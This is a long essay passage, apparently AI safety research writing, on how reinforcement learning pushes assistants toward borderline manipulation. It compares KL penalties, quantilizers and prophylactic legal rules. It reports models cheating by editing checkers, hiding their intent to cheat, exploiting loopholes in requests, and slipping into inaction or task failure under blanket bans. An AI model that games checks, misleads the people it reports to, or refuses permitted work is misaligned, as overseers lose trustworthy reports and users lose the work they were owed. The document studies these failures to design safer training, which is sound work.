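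The KL penalty also does little to preserve the honest message. The penalty depends on how unusual the trained model's messages would have been for the starting model, and much less on what the trained model has stopped writing. An assistant that dropped the full-evidence message and kept the other six in the same proportions would have a KL divergence of only 0.9. *ARMOR* (2026) found this asymmetry in training on reasoning problems. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but the reverse divergence, which grows when a model drops some of its old answers, fell much more slowly.

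### Choosing at random among the better messages

A quantilizer also limits optimization. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from a fixed fraction at the top of the ranking. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the trusted distribution if it picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%.

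Picking from the top fraction q makes an action at most 1/q times likelier, so if people doing a task cause hidden harm that averages k, a quantilizer that imitates them causes hidden harm of at most k/q on average. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this is the best possible guarantee when the score can underestimate an action's value by only a limited amount. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

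This protects people well against rare disasters. The starting model writes the invented figure 0.1% of the time, so if the overseer forgot to punish it, a 10% quantilizer would send it at most ten times as often, or 1% of the time. A KL penalty sets no fixed limit of this kind. With the penalties back in place, however, the quantilizer's top 10% consists of every appeal to regret, every anchored message and half of the omissions. It would send appeals to regret 20% of the time, anchored messages 40% and omissions 40%, and would never send the full evidence. A 1% quantilizer would send only appeals to regret.

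The quantilizer fails here because borderline tactics are fairly common in the distribution it starts from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For a language model, an obvious candidate is its own output before RL, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. But models learn from human writing, which includes advertisements, grant applications and excuses. If such a model writes a borderline message one time in ten, a 10% quantilizer may write one every time.

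MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, if a quantilizer raises the share of borderline messages from 1% to 10% and the assistant writes one message a month, the chance that the reviewer receives at least one borderline message in a year rises from 11% to 72%.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. In all three games, RL agents got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at it. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game. Imitation did somewhat better in the other two, even though one of them, a pinball game, was the only case in which the theory offered a guarantee.

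Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the argument for weaker optimization, that an agent has to optimize harder to find a way to game its reward than to find the intended behavior. But it does not expect the safety benefit to justify the lost performance, because weaker optimization restricts good plans as much as bad ones. The argument also fits manipulation poorly, since leaving out the false alarms takes less effort than explaining them.

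### When more optimization makes the result worse

The best-known measurements of optimization against an imperfect reward come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's scores.

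The gold score first rose and then fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows

d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the size of the smaller reward model and its data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve using up to 1,000 drafts per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall under RL.

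At any given divergence, a KL penalty raised the model's score from the smaller reward model but not its gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Unlike boundary pressure, overoptimization requires an error in the reward. With a perfect model of how often reviewers approve each message, the water company could not overoptimize. The message that implies a consensus would still earn a higher reward than the one that gives the full evidence if reviewers approved it more often. Stopping optimization when the gold score peaks protects against manipulation only if the gold score comes from people who know what the message leaves out.

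Even a small divergence can reduce accuracy. Picking the best of 12 replies produces a KL divergence of about 1.6, compared with about 6 for the best of 1,000. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political study, picking the best of about 12 replies made the claims slightly less accurate.

### Rare messages with enormous scores

A KL penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as true value plus error and ask how often the error is very large. Very large errors are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve. They are still uncommon in a heavy-tailed distribution, but frequent enough to dominate an average.

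Suppose the chance that a message's error exceeds t is 1/t² for every t above 1. A model that raises the chance of an error above 100 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 increases its average reward by about 2, at a KL divergence of 0.036. Raising the chance of an error above 10,000 from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 increases the average reward by about as much, at a KL divergence of only 0.0008. The model can therefore get a large reward while staying almost indistinguishable from its starting version, even if its messages are no better on average.

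When errors are light-tailed, this trick requires too much divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and found that a model that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, with a divergence of over 13. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they warn that the errors in future reward models may be heavy-tailed.

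The reviewer can only say yes or no, so no single message to her can earn an enormous reward. An assistant that earns a share of sales is at greater risk, because one customer might hand over her life savings. A message that persuades a customer to do that is probably a clear case of manipulation, so heavy tails explain rare disasters better than they explain a general drift into the grey zone. A small, steady advantage is enough to explain that drift.

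### How firmly current training holds a model

Many developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for such training, omits it because a model has to move far from its starting version to learn long chains of reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists several more projects that omit the penalty and two that keep it. One project, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty kept the model so close to its starting version that its math scores stopped improving.

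*Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because its two processors did not have enough memory to hold a second copy of the model for comparison. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) kept the penalty for stability, although removing it made almost no difference to the final scores.

Where developers do use a penalty, β can be tiny. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a β of 0.0001 was enough to stop training from collapsing. The model still exploited its reward, sometimes by leaving its reasoning section empty, which satisfied the format rule. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers contained more empty sections.

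Such values do little to restrain a model. Suppose approval earns 1 point, and a tactic that starts at 1% of messages wins approval one percentage point more often than the alternatives. If β is 0.04, a value that *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats as strong, the tactic's share rises to only 1.3% at the optimum. If β is 0.001, it rises to 99.6%. The comparison is rough because projects scale their rewards and average their penalties differently.

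These examples mostly come from mathematics and similar problems, where a program can check the answer. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that a KL penalty makes more sense with a learned reward model, whose training data came from the starting version of the model. Training for persuasion and advice uses a learned reward model, so the examples do not show that developers train assistants without restraint. But restraint reduces performance in these examples, and a developer may drop it for that reason.

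### Messages that training never tries

The formula for p* describes where training would end if it ran long enough and tried everything. In practice, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model writes a sample of responses, receives rewards for them and adjusts a little at a time. Training cannot reward a tactic that never appears in the sample. If the model initially uses a tactic in 1% of messages, a run that samples 100,000 messages will include about 1,000 examples of it. If the model initially uses it in one message in a million, the run has about a 10% chance of including it at all.

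Limited exploration therefore protects people much more from exotic schemes, such as Yudkowsky's imaginary AI that alters brains, than from common tactics. The first batch of drafts already includes some that order information favorably or leave some of it out.

RL also tends to change a model no more than the reward requires. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the many ways to solve a new task, RL on a model's own outputs favors those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Training on other people's examples can move a model much further from the original. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds, in a theoretical analysis, that without a KL penalty a model converges on whichever successful strategies were most likely at the start.

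If the reviewer would approve the pump system on the full evidence, an assistant that usually writes honest reports earns no more reward by writing anything else, so the preference for familiar behavior helps keep it honest. But that preference only decides between messages that earn equal reward, and the two messages no longer do when implying a consensus wins more approvals. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the starting model.

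### Honesty as a habit

The most serious objection to Premise 3 is that a trained model may not search for the best permitted message. The search takes place during training and produces a set of habits, one of which may be to report evidence fairly. A person brought up to be honest does not usually calculate how misleading a letter could be before somebody objected. A model trained on honest examples and on written principles that explain them might likewise never consider the implied consensus.

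Some behavior fits this picture, such as GPT-6 Astra never lying in its solo runs of the vending machine business, where profit was the only score. But in the Old Bailey experiment, the effect of clean demonstrations did not last once the researchers rewarded the prosecutor only for changing the juror's mind. A habit of honesty seems more likely to survive if later training does not reward the model for breaking it.

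Even a lasting habit may give little guidance in borderline cases. A model may reliably refuse to invent figures, but every short report leaves something out, and training can gradually shift what the model omits without ever producing a message that conflicts with the habit. To keep the habit from narrowing in this way, a developer would need to reward complete reports as well as avoid rewarding lies.

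### Knowing what a rule is for

A model that understands why manipulation is wrong could apply the ban to cases its wording does not settle. Some evidence suggests that models have this understanding. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) asked language models whether people in short stories had broken a rule. The models' answers depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, as people's do, even when the researchers varied the instructions and the answer scale. On the original set of stories, however, the models gave the text more weight than the researchers had expected. A model that leans toward the text would more readily accept a message that is literally true.

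Judging a rule is also different from obeying it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's request. In one scenario, the model had gold rings and was told to keep as many as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some gold rings." The user wants several rings, so a model that gives exactly one is exploiting the wording, while a model that gives none is disobeying.

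In a separate multiple-choice question, all but the smallest models always chose the answer that the user wanted more than one. Llama-3.1-70B still gave exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the wording, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 did not. Claude gave more than one, though usually no more when it had a larger supply.

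Another scenario used tax rules of the form "A and B or C," which have two readings because they lack a comma. A client might owe 30% on one reading and 10% on the other. The researchers swapped the two rates in some cases, so a model that always chose the same reading would not benefit clients overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not exploited the word "some," was among the models that switched readings to suit the client. Whether a model follows a rule's purpose in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another.

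The models in these scenarios got their goals from instructions, and nobody trained them to exploit loopholes. The results show that understanding a request does not guarantee respect for its purpose, but they don't show how optimization affects that respect. Researchers could test this by taking a model that gives several rings, rewarding it for each ring it keeps, and punishing it only for outright refusals. If it learned to give only one ring, it would have moved to the edge of the rule while still knowing what the user meant. All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

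### Overshooting the line

Poor control can push a system over the line or keep it away. Suppose the assistant aims for a pressure of 7.1, where punishment begins under the 90% rule, but its messages miss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of them will be clear violations. If the assistant accounts for its errors and the penalty is 20, it does best by aiming for 5.9, and fewer than one message in 100 crosses the line. Imprecision then creates a safety margin, as the random judge did, but only for an agent that has learned how large its errors are and faces a large enough penalty.

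RL can teach a model this margin because it penalizes messages the model itself writes. Early in training, or when checks are rare, the model may not have received enough penalties to learn it. Stopping early can then leave a model that has learned that pressure works but not how much pressure is penalized.

Training can also change a model suddenly. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a run on arithmetic puzzles with a β of 0.001 in which the reward crashed to zero around step 900. According to the paper, this happened because a KL penalty limits the average distance from the starting model but does not suppress individual updates that change the model sharply. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that the penalty can produce extremely large updates. These collapses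 made models worse at mathematics, and neither paper measured manipulation. A sudden change in an assistant could make it incoherent, more honest or more deceptive, so a developer who relies on the penalty still has to test what the model writes after each stage of training.

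## Rules that forbid more than the core wrong

Developers who can't count on a system failing to find the borderline cases of a prohibition can widen the prohibition instead. If they forbid everything that even slightly resembles manipulation, the most influential message still permitted may be one that hardly anyone would object to. This is a prophylactic rule, which forbids some harmless acts to prevent a wrong that is hard to detect or define. Caminker (2001) describes prophylactic rules in constitutional law as rules that seem to "overprotect" a right by giving people more than the right itself appears to require.

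Some American lawyers thought that courts had no authority to make such rules. Strauss (1988), in *The Ubiquity of Prophylactic Rules*, replied that constitutional law is full of them and needs them, because judges have to allow for their own mistakes. Judges can make more mistakes with a test that targets exactly the core wrong than with a blunter one. For example, courts are suspicious of almost any law that restricts speech because of its content. Some of these laws are harmless, but judges cannot reliably tell when officials are suppressing an opinion they dislike.

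### A confession, a lease and a sidewalk

The core wrong behind *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) is forcing suspects to incriminate themselves. Whether police pressure amounts to force is a vague question, and judges often had to answer it from conflicting accounts of what happened in a closed room. The Supreme Court therefore required police to tell suspects in custody about their rights to silence and a lawyer. If the police don't, prosecutors cannot use the suspect's statements in their main case.

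The *Miranda* rule excludes some voluntary confessions. In *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority said it was easy to imagine suspects confessing without a warning and without any hint of compulsion. The Court accepts this excess only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For instance, prosecutors may use an unwarned statement, but not a compelled one, to challenge a defendant's testimony. Terence Tekoh, a nursing assistant, wrote an apology after a sheriff's deputy questioned him without warnings. A jury acquitted him of sexual assault, and he then sued the deputy. The Court held that the missing warnings alone did not entitle him to damages, because such lawsuits would add little protection and burden the courts.

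Each exception to a rule creates a new borderline. In *Oregon v. Elstad* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a confession that a suspect made after proper Miranda warnings, although he had already confessed without them. Some police officers then learned to question suspects first, obtain a confession, give the warnings and have the suspect repeat it. The Court rejected this tactic in *Missouri v. Seibert* (2004).

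In the English case *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The core wrong is a trustee enriching himself at the beneficiary's expense. The court did not find that he had done this, since the child could not have had the lease anyway, but it still made him hand over the lease and the profits. If trustees could keep leases refused to their beneficiaries, they would have little reason to argue hard for renewal, and nobody else would know how hard they had tried. Trustees can usually avoid the rule by getting their beneficiaries' informed consent, which a child cannot give.

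The third example is a 2007 Massachusetts law that created 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinic entrances. *Court Rejects Zone to Buffer Abortion Clinic* (Liptak, 2014) reports that officials pointed to a history of harassment and violence, including shootings at two clinics in 1994. The law kept most people off the public sidewalk inside the zone, whatever they meant to do there. According to the ABA Journal's *35-foot buffer zone for abortion-clinic protests violates First Amendment, SCOTUS rules*, the lead plaintiff, Eleanor McCullen, wanted to talk quietly with women entering the clinics. The law stopped her from doing so inside the zone, although she could still shout to them from outside it.

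In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), all nine justices voted to strike down the buffer zone law. According to an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, the majority considered the law neutral about what people said but not narrowly tailored to its purpose. Alliance Defending Freedom, which welcomed the ruling, quotes the majority as saying that no other state was known to have such fixed zones. SCOTUSblog's *Court strikes down abortion clinic “buffer zone”* adds that the state had shown a problem at only one clinic, once a week, and had not prosecuted anyone under its other laws for 17 years. The police found a painted line easier to enforce, but the majority answered that "the prime objective of the First Amendment is not efficiency."

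The extra restrictions in these cases burdened different people. *Miranda* burdens the state, which can avoid the problem by reading out a warning. *Keech* burdens trustees, who have agreed to put someone else's interests first and know more than anyone about what they did. The Massachusetts law burdened people who had harassed nobody and could comply only by leaving. An AI system that advises a reviewer is more like the trustee, because it has access to the facts it left out. But a strict rule for the system can also deprive the reviewer of a warning she needed.

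### What a buffer does to an optimizer

In the enforcement models, influence equals pressure. If the overseer punishes only what 90% of judges condemn, the agent stops just short of 7.1. If she instead sets the limit at 4, the agent still goes as far as the rule allows, but hardly any judge objects to what it does there. The table uses the judges' curve with s = 0.5.

| | Line at 7.1 | Line at 4 |
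|---|---|---|
| Agent's influence | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Judges who would condemn its message | 90% | 2% |
| Messages forbidden, if spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 29% | 60% |
| Chance that a random judge would accept a random forbidden message | 2% | 33% |
| Penalty needed to stop the agent going to 10 | 2.9 | 6.0 |

The stricter line reduces influence by 3.1 units, or 44%. Most judges would accept messages up to a pressure of 6, so by their standard 2.0 of the lost units were lawful. Fewer than one judge in ten would object to a message with a pressure below 4.9, so 0.9 of the lost units were clearly lawful.

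Those lost units can include messages the reader would have wanted. If a pump failure in midwinter would leave a hospital without water, dwelling on that danger may be the fairest way to describe it. A rule against frightening messages would forbid that description as well as the water company assistant's exaggerated appeal to regret.

A buffer also makes mistakes less serious. If the agent aims for 4 but misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of its messages break the rule, but only about 4% exceed 4.9 and fewer than one in a billion exceed 7.1.

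The buffer does not reduce boundary pressure, because the agent gains as much from one more unit of pressure at 4 as at 7.1. An agent near the new line has the same reason to exploit any doubt about where that line is, and prophylactic rules are often vague themselves. For example, police have to give *Miranda* warnings only to suspects in custody, and one of Tekoh's trial judges admitted his apology as evidence because the judge thought Tekoh was not in custody when he was questioned at his workplace.

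The limit also has to be set on the right scale. If the water company's seven messages are evenly spaced, leaving out the false alarms scores 3.3 for pressure, so a limit of 4 would still allow it. An overseer who considers this omission borderline could lower the limit further or require every report to state the number of false alarms.

The rule in *Keech* instead takes away all of the trustee's profit, so he gains nothing by acting close to what is forbidden. In the models, this would make the reward flat, and the agent would have no reason to prefer 4 to 0. The equivalent for an AI system is a path-specific objective that gives it no reward for changing the reader's mind.

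### Precise rules, standards and purposes

A buffer can be a precise rule, such as 35 feet, or a standard, such as "stay well clear of anything misleading." In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less work each time someone has to follow or apply them, so they make more sense for acts that happen often.

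Suppose working out a detailed rule about savings figures costs £100,000, and having people judge messages by a standard costs £2 more per message than applying the rule. The rule is cheaper once the assistant has written more than 50,000 messages. A widely used chatbot passes that number quickly, which favors rules.

This calculation leaves out how an optimizer responds to the rule. A ban on savings figures above the most likely estimate doesn't cover misleading charts, and a system that tries many drafts will find them. A standard covers even tactics that nobody has thought of. Kaplow pointed out that a rule can be as detailed as a standard, but only if its writers foresee the details. Precise buffers therefore work best when the behavior just outside them is harmless, or when the rule lists what is permitted and forbids everything else.

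Tax authorities have tried another approach because taxpayers kept finding arrangements that complied with every specific rule. Many countries now have a general anti-avoidance rule, under which the tax owed can depend on why someone made an arrangement as well as what it was. The United Kingdom's version, in force since 2013, applies only if a tax advantage was one of the main purposes and the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action." Two people who take similar steps could therefore owe different amounts of tax if only one of them had an ordinary business reason. This departs from Justice Holmes's view that a company may deliberately go as close to a legal line as it can.

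The British test still favors taxpayers in many doubtful cases, because it allows any arrangement that a reasonable person could defend, much as the 90% rule allows a message when more than 10% of judges accept it. At first the tax authority could only cancel the tax advantage, so an aggressive taxpayer risked little more than legal fees and interest. In 2016 Parliament added a penalty of 60% of the disputed tax.

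Applying a purpose test to an AI system would mean examining how it chose a message. Suppose two assistants send the same accurate report, with the successes first. One always uses that order, while the other wrote 1,000 drafts and picked the one most likely to win approval. An investigator could distinguish the two by checking their selection logs.

Logs are less helpful when the selection happened during training, because the finished model may write the persuasive version without considering any other. Its written reasoning is also unreliable evidence. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a model under stronger optimization learned to hide its intent to cheat while still cheating. The purpose test is easier to apply to developers, by asking what they rewarded.

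### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the opposite of a buffer because it forbids only some manipulation. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when they meet further conditions. The technique must aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. A separate clause on systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation has the same harm requirement.

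Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers only systems that meet all of these conditions. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is done openly and respects people's ability to choose for themselves. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

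All seven of the water company's messages would probably be lawful under Article 5. Even the invented figure, which clearly deceives the reviewer, may cause only some wasted spending on a mediocre monitoring system. Other laws may still apply, including fraud law, and the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices protect consumers without requiring significant harm. But an optimizer bound only by Article 5 could use clear manipulation whenever the stakes for each person were low enough. Its borderline cases would be about how much harm counts as significant.

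One reason for such a narrow ban is the size of the fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vague ban with fines that large could frighten companies away from ordinary advertising and useful advice. Article 5 is broad in one respect, because it covers manipulative effects even if the developer did not intend them. The guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings during training from human feedback.

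### Three stricter designs

A developer can go further than the law, for example by penalizing any message that even a few raters condemn. With a 10% threshold, the agent stopped at 4.9, and it stopped further back when raters disagreed more. But raters make mistakes, and a low threshold turns many of these mistakes into penalties. Suppose each of 20 raters wrongly condemns an acceptable message 5% of the time, and two objections are enough for a penalty. About 26% of acceptable messages would then be penalized, or 64% if one objection were enough.

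A low threshold also gives a small group a veto. If one in ten of the water company's judges opposes AI on principle and condemns every message that recommends the pump system, the assistant can avoid penalties only by recommending against the system or staying silent. The company could reduce both problems by requiring judges to name the false impression or the improper pressure, and having other people check their reasons. This would take more work, and tactics that are hard to describe would again get some benefit of the doubt.

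Another design increases the penalty gradually, so that the agent has no threshold to stop just short of. The result depends on how the penalty increases. If influence equals pressure x and the penalty is a fixed multiple of x, the agent chooses no pressure when the multiple is above 1 and the maximum of 10 when it is below 1. A penalty of x²/8 makes it stop at 4. But if influence becomes twice as valuable to the agent, it chooses 8, where 98% of judges would condemn its message. A fixed penalty of 20 for any pressure above 4 would still keep it at 4.

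A penalty of 20 times the share of judges who condemn a message restrains the agent better when stakes are higher, because it rises steeply where opinion turns against the agent. Doubling the value of influence moves the agent only from 4.2 to 4.6. But if influence becomes four times as valuable, the agent goes to 10 despite this penalty, and it would also cross the sharp line. Developers who cannot predict the stakes therefore need a large margin in both the size of the penalty and the position of the line.

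*Countdown-Code* gives some evidence about the size of penalties. Khalifa and colleagues gave language models arithmetic puzzles and the program that checked the answers. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing either the puzzle or the checker. One model was first trained on examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After RL without a penalty, it cheated more than 96% of the time. The researchers then subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for a successful cheat. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles honestly.

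Adding a prohibition to the prompt reduced cheating faster but made the model worse at the task. With the milder wording, it solved only about 40% of the puzzles honestly, and with the stricter wording it solved none. A ban can therefore stop useful work along with the wrongdoing, even when its wording forbids only the wrongdoing.

This experiment compared penalties of different sizes for one clear violation, not a penalty that grows as behavior approaches a line. Cheating was also easy to detect by comparing the files before and after to see whether the model had changed them. No check that simple would show whether the reviewer had been manipulated by an anchored estimate.

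The third design gives up on separating good influence from bad. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed as a stopgap that an AI should compare what a person ends up valuing with what she would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and pay a penalty for any difference. His formula uses a similarity score that is 1 when the two sets of values are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. If the AI has not reduced the person's power, the amount of manipulation is

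1/similarity − 1.

A similarity of 0.5 therefore counts as 1 unit of manipulation, whether the AI brainwashed her or recommended a good book.

Harms admitted that this proposal would discourage an AI from even discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes had it in mind when he objected that a plain fact can change what someone values, though he later added a note to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that he might have overstated the point. He makes the same objection to penalties for having a large impact on the world, since good advice can change a person's goals as much as manipulation can.

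The stopgap can be too narrow as well as too broad. If wanting the pump project to continue counts as one of the reviewer's values, the assistant is penalized for changing her mind by showing her the full evidence. If only deeper values count, such as wanting a reliable water supply at a reasonable price, the assistant is not penalized for the invented figure, because it changes only what she believes. An AI with this penalty might also refuse to help someone resist a manipulator, since she would have given in without its help. It might even try to reverse changes that its earlier advice caused and that she now welcomes.

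Harms has since withdrawn the larger formula that included this penalty, after finding that it could reward an AI for making the world worse by most people's standards. He still favors building AI whose only goal is to remain open to correction. According to the notes to an interview he recorded with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, essentially no experiments had tested this idea.

### The inaction trap

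A system can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls this the inaction trap. In its experiments, language models that received penalties for bad actions but no reward for completing the task ended every training run with a success rate of zero.

Adding an outcome reward to the penalty solved the problem. Li and Shi trained models on simulated customer service and computer administration tasks with rules to follow, such as checking a precondition before acting. Models trained with only the outcome reward learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Those trained with both still completed most tasks and almost never broke the rules.

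In a harder test with real computer commands, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. The model took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 when there was no penalty, so it had not become passive. But it completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so this is a weak test of how much the penalty hurts performance.

Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific actions that a program can check, but never a lack of progress, because a model can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. They also pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good action and show the model a few examples of good behavior at the start. Adding only the penalties did not reliably produce models that both finished the task and followed the rules.

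Their rules have little effect on whether the agent can finish its task, which helps explain why it gave up so little by obeying them. A ban on manipulation is different if the outcome reward depends on the reviewer's approval. The reward then favors the tactics that the penalty discourages, so using it to prevent inaction restores the pressure toward borderline cases. In the Old Bailey experiment, for example, the penalty limited persuasion as well as forbidden strategies.

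The water company could avoid this by rewarding each required fact in a report, such as the 30 false alarms or the most likely saving, instead of rewarding approval.
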